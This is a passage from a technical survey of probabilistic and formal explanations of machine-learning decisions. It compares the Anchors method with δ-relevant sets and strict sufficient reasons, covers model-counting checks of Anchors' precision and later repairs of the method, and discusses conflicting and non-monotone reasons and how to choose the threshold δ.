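The students were usually right when they relied on anchors, and they knew when a rule did not apply. They were also faster with anchors, taking 13 seconds per prediction after one explanation on Adult, compared with 28.5 seconds with LIME. In a poll, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

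But the students with anchors answered far fewer questions. After one explanation on the prison data, both groups were about 98% correct, and the LIME group answered more than twice as many questions. On Adult with two explanations, the LIME group was slightly more accurate and answered slightly more questions. The study is small, but it supports anchors for users who prefer no answer to a wrong one.

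### Anchors compared with δ-relevant sets

| | Minimum δ-relevant set | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Features keep their exact values | Features keep their values, or stay in a range |
| Completions | From any stated distribution; uniform in the original definition | From resampled rows, replaced words or covered image patches |
| Precision | Exactly defined, at least δ | Estimated, at least δ except with probability η |
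| Preference | Fewest features | Largest coverage |
| Guaranteed size | The smallest possible | None |

Fixing every feature at its exact value always gives a precision of 1, but a rule that only keeps every feature in its range can cover inputs with different decisions. According to Alibi, there may then be no rule that reaches the threshold, in which case the program returns the best rule that fell short. Users therefore need to check the reported precision even when they set the threshold to 0.95.

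When features are binary and all inputs are equally likely, a rule with k conditions covers 1/2^k of the inputs, so coverage and size rank rules the same way. On real data the rankings can differ. A rule with one condition that holds for 5% of people covers 5% of them, while a rule with two independent conditions that each hold for 90% covers 81%. If both rules meet the precision threshold, a search for the smallest set chooses the first, and Anchors prefers the second. Coverage is the more useful measure for a user who wants a rule that applies to many cases.

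Anchors does not guarantee that its rule is minimum or even subset-minimal. Precision is not monotone for the function that returns 1 unless exactly two of its three inputs are 1. As calculated earlier, its precision at (1,1,1) is 5/8 for the empty set, 1/2 for any one or two features and 1 for all three. At δ = 0.6, the empty rule passes, so a search that starts from the empty set finds the minimum immediately, whereas deletion cannot remove any feature from the full set.

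At δ = 0.95, only the full set passes. Anchors finds it too, but the precision falls when it adds the first condition, so the estimates do not guide the search. This becomes a problem if we add ten features that the function ignores. Fixing an ignored feature leaves the precision at 5/8, while fixing one that matters lowers it to 1/2. The ten rules with one ignored feature each therefore take all ten places on the shortlist. Combinations of ignored features keep filling the shortlist in later rounds, until too few are left. The search ends with a rule of 12 features, although three are enough. Deletion would free the ten ignored features and return the other three.

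Like the greedy search for whole-model sets, a search from the empty rule therefore works badly when several features matter only in combination.

### Checking anchors by model counting

*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, 2019) checks the precision reported for Anchors rules. Like the deletion tool described earlier, its method writes a binarized neural network as a logical formula and counts the solutions. To calculate the precision, it adds formulas for the anchor and the set of valid inputs, then divides the number of solutions that give the explained decision by the total number.

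They trained one network on each of the three tables Ribeiro and colleagues had used. Each network had three internal blocks and an output block, with about 25 neurons per layer. The resulting formulas had between 21,000 and 75,000 variables and up to 290,000 clauses. For each network, they computed anchors for 300 random test inputs at δ = 0.95 and estimated both counts with ApproxMC3, a version of ApproxMC.

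Anchors reported an average precision of over 0.99 on all three datasets. The table shows the average difference between the reported precision and the counted precision. The last column covers only completions that differ from the explained input in at most half of the free features.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the network | Gap, all completions | Gap, nearby completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
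| Prison data | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Adult | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

On Adult, the anchors' average precision over all completions was therefore about 0.65, which means an average failure rate of roughly 35%, far above the permitted 5%.

The counter's formal guarantee is too weak to establish these figures. With the settings that Narodytska and colleagues used, it guarantees only that each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true value with probability 0.8, so a ratio of two counts could be off by a factor of more than three. Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on earlier tests, in which the actual error was about 4%, and on similar results in their own preliminary experiments. They note that ordinary sampling would also have worked for the column with all completions. The Hoeffding sample sizes given earlier would have given a tighter guarantee there. Model counting is more useful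 for the last column, where the completions must meet an extra constraint.

### Sampling error or a different distribution

The gap may exist because Anchors estimated the precision inaccurately under its own distribution, or because the precision is lower when every combination of values counts equally.

The guarantee limits how much of the gap sampling error can explain. If it holds, about 95% of the anchors have a true precision of at least 0.95 under Anchors' own distribution. Even if the rest had a precision of 0, the average would be about 0.90. Sampling error can therefore explain at most about 0.09 of the gap, which leaves at least 0.25 on Adult, 0.16 on the prison data and 0.04 on Lending. Sampling error probably explains much less, since a rule with a precision near 0 would almost never pass the test.

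Results on real test rows support the same conclusion. Ribeiro and colleagues' anchors for Adult kept the decision for about 96% of matching rows with each of their three models. Those models were not binarized networks, so the comparison is indirect, but sampling errors seem unlikely to explain the gap between 96% in that test and 65% in the other.

A change of distribution can produce a gap this large. Suppose a model predicts a high income for anyone with a large capital gain, and 1% of people in the data have one. If a rule for a low income leaves this feature free, resampled rows change the decision 1% of the time. If instead the feature's three values are equally likely, a third of the completions change the decision. The rule's precision falls from 0.99 to 0.67 without any error in the estimate. Lending's smaller gap fits this explanation, because Ribeiro and colleagues found that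 a very high or low credit score was enough to settle the decision there. Once a rule fixes the credit score, the distribution of the other features matters less.

Narodytska and colleagues conclude that some of the precisions Anchors reports are unrealistically high. This is true if a reader takes the rule to cover every combination of values, but it does not show that Anchors badly estimates precision under its own sampling distribution. Running Anchors with uniform completions and counting again would have separated the effect of the distribution from estimation error. The MNIST comparison by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, has the same limitation.

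### Are only nearby inputs relevant?

One defence of Anchors is that it offers local explanations, so its rules should be judged on inputs similar to the explained one. Counting only nearby completions (last column of the table above) reduced the gap considerably on Adult but only slightly on the other two datasets.

The restriction was fairly loose, however. For an input with ten free features that have four values each, about 8% of the completions differ from the input in at most five features, and three-quarters of those differ in exactly five, the most the rule allows. A narrower neighbourhood would probably have given higher precisions, as a large σ does for the distance-weighted distribution.

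The defence also weakens one of the main arguments for anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues criticise linear explanations because users cannot tell which inputs they apply to, whereas an anchor applies whenever its conditions hold. If an anchor is reliable only near the explained input, users must again judge which inputs are near enough, because the rule does not specify this.

A better defence is that impossible inputs should not count as counterexamples. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) tests this using background knowledge, in the form of rules that exclude impossible combinations of values. An explanation counts as correct only if it is a strict reason over the allowed inputs. With these rules, the share of correct explanations from SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values, rose from about 40% to 80% on most datasets. Under the same rules, Anchors typically exceeded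 60% and LIME 40%. Impossible inputs therefore account for many apparent errors, but a good share of the anchors still had counterexamples among the allowed inputs. Most of the correct explanations from all three tools also contained features that a formal method could remove.

Without such knowledge, the results are much worse. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) checked explanations for every distinct input in five datasets and found counterexamples to most anchors in four of the datasets.

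| Dataset | Anchors with a counterexample | LIME explanations with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German | 99.7% | 85.3% |

Anchors does not guarantee that its rules pass this test, since a rule with a precision of 0.999 can still have counterexamples. The figures therefore show how rarely a high estimated precision means certainty, but they do not measure how often the rules fail. The counted precisions are more informative about that.

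### What Anchors does with text

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, found that the official code for text does not follow the published description. By default, it replaces words with a marker for an unknown word instead of with similar words. They prove that this is equivalent to removing each word outside the anchor independently with probability 1/2.

This makes the link to δ-relevant sets exact. If we treat each position in the text as a binary feature, with its word either present or removed, all completions are equally likely, as in the original definition. The code also searches for the shortest rule instead of the one with the largest coverage, which would take a lot of computation to find.

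Beam search is hard to analyse, so Lopardo and colleagues study an exhaustive version of Anchors. It considers every possible anchor, keeps those with a precision of at least 0.95, and selects the shortest, breaking ties by precision. In the terms used here, it finds a minimum δ-relevant set. They show that sampled precisions lead to the same choice as exact ones with high probability if the best anchor is clearly better than the others and the samples are large enough. For a 50-word review, their bound requires about 120,000 completions per anchor. The exhaustive version is therefore a tool for proofs, though in their experiments its results were very similar to those of the official code.

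They apply it to classifiers that multiply each word's count by a weight that is larger for rarer words, and they prove three results for these classifiers.

- A word that the classifier ignores never appears in the anchor. This requires exact precisions, and the official code, which uses estimates, sometimes violates it.
- If the classifier requires several words to be present, the anchor can omit one that occurs often.
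- For a linear classifier, the anchor takes words in order of their coefficient multiplied by their rarity weight, starting with the highest, and never includes words that count against the decision. The proof relies on a normal approximation that improves as the text gets more distinct words.

The second result can mislead users. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". If "very" occurs four times and is free, all four copies disappear with probability 1/16 (0.0625), which exceeds the permitted failure rate of 0.05, so the anchor must include "very". With five copies the probability is 1/32 (about 0.031), and the anchor contains only "good". In 100 runs of the official code, "very" was usually dropped from the anchor when its count rose from four to five. The classifier requires both words whatever the count. The anchor with only "good" is still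 correct, because at least one of the five copies of "very" survives with probability of about 0.97.

The third result matches the earlier rule for linear models that the features with the highest scores form a minimum set. To test it, Lopardo and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three collections of reviews and compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words. They then did the same for neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, using the gradient of the output with respect to each word in place of the coefficient. The table gives the average overlap, measured as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. The second figure in each cell covers only reviews where the model's confidence was below 0.75.

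| Model | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 / 0.82 | 0.35 / 0.80 | 0.32 / 0.59 |
| Network, 3 layers | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.82 | 0.45 / 0.68 |
| Network, 10 layers | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.81 |
| Network, 20 layers | 0.73 / – | 0.60 / – | 0.63 / 0.74 |

The match is good for uncertain predictions but often poor overall. When a model is very confident, removing half the words rarely changes its decision, so many different short anchors pass. The official code then picks one of them more or less at random instead of choosing the most precise. For these confident predictions, the highlighted words may therefore overlap little with the words that most influenced the decision.

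For networks, the result is experimental, not proved. Lopardo and colleagues suggest using the gradients directly to explain a decision faster when the model's internals are available. A user would still have to test the chosen words by sampling to know their precision.

### Tests and repairs from 2025 and 2026

Two anchors for different decisions can apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely because each anchor has high precision. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, reran the original experiments and found such conflicts in every use case. They used a SAT solver to look for a valid input that satisfies both anchors, after excluding contradictions such as a length that is both 17 and above 30.

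A conflict between anchors is more serious when the rules are short. Suppose two anchors for opposite decisions have two conditions each, all on different binary features, and all inputs are equally likely. A quarter of the inputs that match one anchor also match the other, and each of these shared inputs is a failure for at least one anchor. The two failure rates must therefore add up to at least 25%, so the anchors cannot both have a precision of 0.95. With five conditions each, the shared fraction falls to one in 32, and both anchors can have that precision. The solver's test reports a conflict in both cases because it requires only one shared input. But even a rare conflict is a problem for the person it affects. Izza and colleagues point out that an explanation that fits both approved and declined loans does not show why one applicant was declined.

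Anchors can also return rules that are too short to be informative. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) compares Anchors with a method for finding minimum strict reasons in linear models, where the models can decline to classify an input. On Spambase, anchors for classified inputs had 1.24 features on average, far fewer than the strict reasons. On a credit-card dataset and on MNIST, the averages were 0.19 and 0.16, so most anchors were empty. The paper attributes this to imbalanced classes, the base-rate problem described earlier. Alibi likewise treats empty anchors as typical of very imbalanced data, and very long ones as a sign that the input is close to the decision boundary.

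*ReasonX* (2026) takes its rules from a decision tree that approximates the model. On 100 test inputs, these rules had higher precision and coverage than anchors, and ReasonX was 10 to 100 times faster. Raising the required confidence made anchors longer and reduced their coverage, as expected, since each extra condition excludes some inputs. However, the Anchors algorithm produced shorter rules on average and returned one for every input, whereas ReasonX may return none if its tree does not classify the input with enough confidence.

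Another repair aims to make Anchors faster. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) report in *MAnchors* that Anchors can take several hours to explain one input in some settings, mostly because it queries the model repeatedly. The queries also cost money when the model is a large language model behind a paid interface. The paper's method stores an unfinished rule from each search, while the rule is still short and not yet precise enough, and reuses it for similar inputs.

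1. Find the most similar input explained so far. If none is similar enough, run Anchors as usual and store an intermediate rule.
2. Otherwise, replace each condition in the stored rule with the closest feature of the new input. For example, the word "best" in one positive sentence might become "nice" in another.
3. Remove conditions that contribute little, using a small number of samples.
4. Continue the normal search from this rule until the precision reaches the threshold.

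On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, this made explanations 8.74 times as fast and used 87% fewer samples. The final rule still has to pass Anchors' own precision test, so a poor match in step 2 does not weaken the guarantee. A poor match can make the rule longer than necessary, because the search in step 4 cannot remove the conditions it started with.

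## What is lost when the logical guarantee is given up

A reader can apply a strict sufficient reason to other inputs, combine it with other strict reasons, and learn more about a case without having to withdraw the reason. Each of these steps can fail with a δ-relevant set. How much this matters depends mostly on who picks the values of the free features and on what the reader already knows about them.

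### Failing completions and how near they lie

A strict reason has no failing completions, but a δ-relevant set can have a huge number. With 100 free binary features there are about 1.27 × 10^30 completions, so a 1% failure rate allows about 1.3 × 10^28 of them to get a different decision.

If one completion in a hundred fails, someone who meets completions at random will see one failure in a hundred on average, however large the space is. But sometimes an opponent chooses the completions. A spammer, for example, might keep the words listed in a spam filter's explanation and vary the rest of the message. If the spammer can query the filter, random guessing finds a failing completion after 100 attempts on average, and within 300 attempts with probability 0.95. If the explanation is a strict reason, no message that keeps the listed words can change the filter's decision.

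The failure rate also doesn't show how close the nearest failure is to the explained input. The classifier described earlier changes its decision only when exactly one feature differs from the explained input. With 100 free features, its precision is almost exactly 1, yet changing any single feature flips the decision. Another classifier might change its decision only when at least 63 of the 100 free features differ. Its failure rate is far higher, at 0.6%, but an opponent who can change up to 62 features cannot affect the decision.

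Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, considered classifiers with n binary features where all inputs are equally likely. They proved that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, at least half of all inputs are within 1.52·√n feature changes of a wrong one. The proof depends only on the number of wrong inputs, so it also applies to failing completions. With 100 free features and a failure rate of 1%, at least half of the completions are within 15 feature changes of a failing one.

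The proof uses the fact that, among all sets of a given size, a ball (all inputs within some radius of a centre) has the fewest inputs close to it. Even a ball that holds 1% of the inputs covers half of them when expanded by that distance. The explained input may be in the other half, as in the example with 63 changes. Diochnos and colleagues also caution that such bounds do not cover the distributions that produce images or speech.

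### Applying a reason to other inputs

In the running example, (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3), the condition "x1 = 1" is 3/4-relevant for the decision 1 at (1,1,1). The input (1,0,1) also has x1 = 1, but its decision is 0. Every input that satisfies the strict reason "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" gets the decision 1.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* describes a similar failure in a small model that sorts zoo animals into seven classes. The model labels a pit viper a reptile, and Anchors explained this label with four conditions: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four, but the model labels it an amphibian. The strict reason for the reptile label has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. It does not apply to the toad, which has four legs and no tail.

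A longer reason applies to fewer inputs. In the majority vote with 101 inputs, the 16-feature reason for δ = 0.95 covers 2^35 (about 34 billion) times as many inputs as a strict reason with 51 features, and it predicts the decision correctly for 96% of the inputs it covers. The shorter reason is therefore better for predicting many decisions, but it may not be better for a reader who must be right about one particular case.

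In *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022) illustrate the harm exceptions can do with a story. A bank declines Clive's loan application because he is aged 30 to 45 and earns between 50,000 and 70,000. The same bank has just approved his friend Bessie's application for exactly the same reasons. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev add that tests found similar situations with a frequency of up to 99.7%.

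That figure seems to be the share of anchors with at least one counterexample among all possible inputs, as reported earlier for one dataset. It does not count pairs of customers who received the same reason for opposite decisions. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) measure the two problems separately. Their "consistency" is the probability that two inputs given the same explanation get the same prediction. Their "sufficiency" covers every input that an explanation fits, even those given a different explanation, and for anchors it equals the average precision.

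The two measures can differ noticeably. In one published example from the Adult income data, a rule found by Anchors applied to 7,438 test rows, and 389 of these got the opposite prediction. But Anchors gave this rule as the explanation for only 2,364 rows, all with the same prediction, so there was no pair like Bessie and Clive.

Such pairs do occur among movie reviews. The anchors there had a consistency score of 0.54, but the score counts any anchor that appears only once as a complete failure, and 44% of the reviews had such an anchor. Excluding those reviews, consistency is about 0.96, so when two reviews shared an anchor, the model gave them different labels about one time in 25.

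### When one condition explains both decisions

A δ-relevant set offers some protection against Clive's situation. If δ is above 1/2 and all explanations use the same completion distribution, the same condition cannot be δ-relevant for two different decisions, because more than half of the completions would have to get one decision and more than half the other.

This protection disappears if each explanation uses a distribution centred on its own input. The table shows the precision of "x1 = 1" in the running example under the distance-weighted distribution. A larger σ keeps completions closer to the explained input.

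| σ | For the decision 1 at (1,1,1) | For the decision 0 at (1,0,1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.895 | 0.776 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

At σ = 4 and δ = 0.95, "x1 = 1" correctly explains both decisions, because each precision applies to a different neighbourhood. A bank that used such a distribution could give Bessie and Clive the same reason without any calculation error. To avoid this, it would have to include the neighbourhood in the reason.

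A precision measured on one population may also not hold when the model is used on another. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of an animal recogniser whose explanations ignore marsupials, which may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. When they split the Adult data into two populations with different shares of high earners, Anchors had the highest consistency of four tools in one and SHAP in the other. A strict reason remains valid in any population as long as the model stays the same.

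### Reasons that contradict each other

Even with one distribution for all inputs, two conditions can support opposite decisions, as conflicting anchors do. In the running example, three of the four inputs with x3 = 1 get a 0, so "x3 = 1" is 3/4-relevant for the decision 0 at (1,0,1). We saw earlier that "x1 = 1" is 3/4-relevant for the decision 1. Someone who knows only that x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 therefore has equally strong reasons for both decisions.

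In *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024) include an axiom called coherence, which requires that no possible input fit two explanations for different decisions. Strict reasons are always coherent, because an input that fitted both explanations would have to get two different decisions.

They study reasons that have no exceptions in a given dataset but may have some outside it. In the terms used here, such a reason has a precision of 1 when the completions are the matching rows of the dataset. They prove that no method can always satisfy three demands together, even if each explanation only has to list features of the explained input:

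- every input in the dataset gets at least one explanation;
- all the explanations are coherent;
- no explanation contains a feature that the dataset shows to be unnecessary.

A dataset of three animals shows why. The model labels the one that gives milk a mammal, the one with feathers a bird and the one with fins a fish, and no animal has more than one of these features. The mammal has only two explanations without unnecessary features: "gives milk", or "no feathers and no fins". The bird and the fish each have a similar pair, one naming the feature the animal has and one naming the two it lacks. At least two of the three animals must therefore get the same kind of explanation, and those two explanations conflict because a single animal could fit both. If both name a feature that is present, an animal with both features fits them. If both name absent features, an animal with none of the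 three features fits them.

Coherence can also make explanations much longer. On a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, "gives milk" explains why an antelope is a mammal and "has feathers" explains why a crow is a bird. These two reasons conflict for an imaginary animal that has both features. Amgoud and colleagues therefore tried keeping only reasons that conflict with no other reason drawn from the dataset. One such reason for the antelope had 14 features, and removing any one of them would have created a conflict.

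Another approach is to fit a decision tree that agrees with the model on the whole dataset, then give strict reasons for the tree's decisions. In one example, the tree first splits on whether an animal gives milk, so "gives milk" is enough to explain the antelope's classification, and any reason for the crow's must include "no milk". The reasons are short and coherent, but many trees fit the same data, and the chosen tree may disagree with the model on inputs outside the dataset.

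A conflict over an animal with both milk and feathers matters little to a zookeeper, and avoiding it took 14 features. Conflicts matter more when real cases can fit both reasons, as with loan applications.

### Further information and combined rules

A strict reason still holds whatever else the reader learns about the input, but a probabilistic reason can stop holding when the reader learns more. Because precision is not monotone, a reader who knows that x1 = 1 and then learns that x3 = 1 must lower the probability of the decision 1 from 3/4 to 1/2. The explained input is (1,1,1), so anyone who knows the full input already knows that x3 = 1.

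If all completions are equally likely, learning the value of one more binary feature can at most double a reason's failure rate. The value rules out half of the completions, and at worst all the failures are in the half that remains. A reason with a precision of 0.95 is therefore at least 0.90 precise after one more feature and at least 0.80 precise after two. After five, its precision could be zero.

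Under other distributions, learning a rare fact can lower the precision more. If 5% of the completions have some unusual value and exactly these completions fail, the precision is 0.95, but learning that value lowers it to 0. The failures may therefore all occur in one group, such as applicants with a rare medical condition, even though the reason is reliable on average. A user can check for this by adding each remaining feature of the explained input to the set in turn and testing the precision again.

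A reason with no known exceptions can also fail when new data is added. Amgoud and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. In a dataset with only the rows (0,0) and (0,1), "x2 = 0" explains the decision 0 at (0,0) without exception. Adding the row (1,0) introduces an exception, because x2 is also 0 there but the classifier returns 1.

Combining several probabilistic reasons weakens their guarantees further, whereas any number of strict rules always hold together. Suppose an auditor collects rules with a precision of 0.95 each and checks them on random inputs from one common distribution. A rule breaks when an input meets its condition but gets another decision, which happens with probability at most 0.05. Two rules therefore both hold with probability at least 0.90. For twenty rules, the failure probabilities can add up to 1, so there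 is no guarantee that all twenty hold on even one input. If the rules broke independently and every input met all their conditions, all twenty would hold with probability 0.36. If the precisions come from different distributions, even the bound for two rules no longer applies.

Two reasons for the same decision can both hold for an input that gets a different decision. Suppose a model predicts recovery only for patients who take exactly one of two drugs, A and B, and 5% of the patients on each drug also take the other. If completions follow the real distribution, "takes drug A" and "takes drug B" are each a reason for that prediction, with a precision of 0.95. But the model never predicts recovery for patients who take both.

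### What the explanation claims about causes

The feature values in a strict reason guarantee the decision, whereas those in a δ-relevant set usually preserve it when the other features are randomised in a stated way. A δ-relevant set may therefore omit a feature whose value, if different, would have changed the decision.

A strict reason must include every feature whose change alone would flip the decision, because leaving that feature free would allow a failing completion. In the running example at (1,1,1), changing either x1 or x2 alone gives a 0, so every strict reason contains both. But the 3/4-relevant set "x1 = 1" leaves out x2.

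The majority vote is a more extreme case. Suppose the explained input has 51 ones and 50 zeros. Changing any one of the ones would reverse the decision, so the only subset-minimal strict reason contains all 51. At δ = 0.95, any 16 of them are enough, so the explanation omits 35 features even though changing any one of them would reverse the decision.

Losing the guarantee matters when people use explanations to look for discrimination. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider it crucial to find out whether gender appears in any explanation of a declined loan. If gender appears in no subset-minimal strict reason, changing the applicant's gender alone would not have changed the decision, but if we know only that it is absent from the δ-relevant sets, a different gender might still have led to an approval. An auditor can check whether it would have by changing the gender field and running the model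 again.

The weaker claim is often close to what readers want to know. A person who asks why a photograph was labeled "dog" may be satisfied with the pixels that usually produce that label. An applicant whom a bank turns down is more likely to ask what the bank would have decided if one particular entry had been different, and a δ-relevant set does not show that.

### The argument over high-stakes decisions

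Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that formal methods are the only viable way to explain decisions in high-risk settings. Part of their argument is that tools that treat the model as a black box need training data to learn which inputs are likely. That data may be unavailable or out of date after deployment, and it may never have represented the people affected. A strict reason needs no such data. Izza and colleagues add that a decision maker can check a mathematical proof independently. The two sides in a court case would not have to agree first on how likely each kind of applicant is.

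An average failure rate also does little to reassure an individual. A bank that explains each decision with a precision of 0.95 can truthfully say that each reason usually holds. But a customer who finds someone with the same listed features and a different result can reasonably ask what made the difference, which the bank's explanation does not identify.

Researchers who favor probabilistic reasons reply that a guarantee doesn't help people if the reason is too long for them to understand. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people can usually handle only four or five interacting variables at once. In their invented loan example, a strict reason for an approval needs six conditions, covering account age, citizenship, income, debt, credit history and employment. If the reason includes only the income and debt conditions, 2% of the applicants who meet them get a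 different decision. Most applicants would probably learn more from those two conditions and the 2% failure rate than from all six conditions. Wäldchen and colleagues likewise treat the choice as a trade-off in which a higher δ generally requires a larger set.

They can also point out that strict reasons guard against inputs that could never occur. This is a weaker argument for tolerating failures, because one can instead exclude those inputs, as in the earlier test of anchors with background knowledge. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept the criticism and mention early work on excluding such inputs. The length of strict reasons is a better argument for tolerating failures, since excluding impossible inputs may not shorten them enough.

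The two camps are closer than their conclusions suggest. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev concede that strict reasons may be too long for human decision makers and that neural networks remain difficult to explain formally, and they list δ-relevant sets among the possible remedies. Izza and colleagues reject explanations that fit both an approved and a declined loan, yet they also develop methods for finding δ-relevant sets. These sets can also fit both, but with a stated limit on how often that happens.

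If a model is small enough to verify, a bank could give the applicant the probabilistic two-condition reason with its failure rate and keep the strict six-condition reason for an appeal. For a large neural network, a strict reason may be impossible to obtain or may cover most of the input, so the realistic choice is often between a probabilistic reason and an explanation with no guarantee. High precision cannot replace a strict guarantee, however, when an opponent can choose the inputs.

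### Choosing δ

Many experiments set δ to 0.95, but the definition gives no reason to prefer that value. A user can work out a suitable δ from how people will use the explanation. The table gives the lowest δ that guarantees each result.

| Requirement | δ |
|---|---|
| The same condition never explains two different decisions, under one common distribution | above 0.5 |
| Precision stays at 0.90 or more after the reader learns three more binary features, with uniform completions | 0.9875 |
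| Twenty rules hold together on a random input with probability at least 0.95 | 0.9975 |
| At most 10 failures expected among 10,000 random matching cases | 0.999 |
| No failing completion among 2^100 equally likely ones | above 1 − 2^−100 |

Sampling can confirm every value in the table except the last, which requires a proof. δ must be above the base rate of the decision; otherwise the empty set meets the threshold.

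The number of extra features needed for a higher δ depends on the model. In the majority vote, raising δ from 0.95 to 0.999 increases the number of features from 16 to 27 and cuts the permitted failure rate from 5% to 0.1%, so a user who can accept 16 features should probably accept 27.

A higher threshold can also make a rule apply to far fewer cases. Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors on the same Adult record with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95. The rule from the lower threshold applied to 7,438 test rows and had a measured precision of 0.95. The rule from the higher threshold had a precision of 0.98 but applied to only 1,690 rows, less than a quarter as many. The first rule's precision was also far above its threshold of 0.5, which is why an explanation should include its measured precision as well as δ.

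Koriche and colleagues fix the number of features instead of δ in their loan example. This suits cases where the reader's attention is the main constraint. If a bank fixes δ, all its customers get reasons that meet the same minimum precision, but some reasons are much longer than others. Fixing the size keeps the reasons similar in length but makes some much less reliable, and customers can only tell if the bank states the precision of each.
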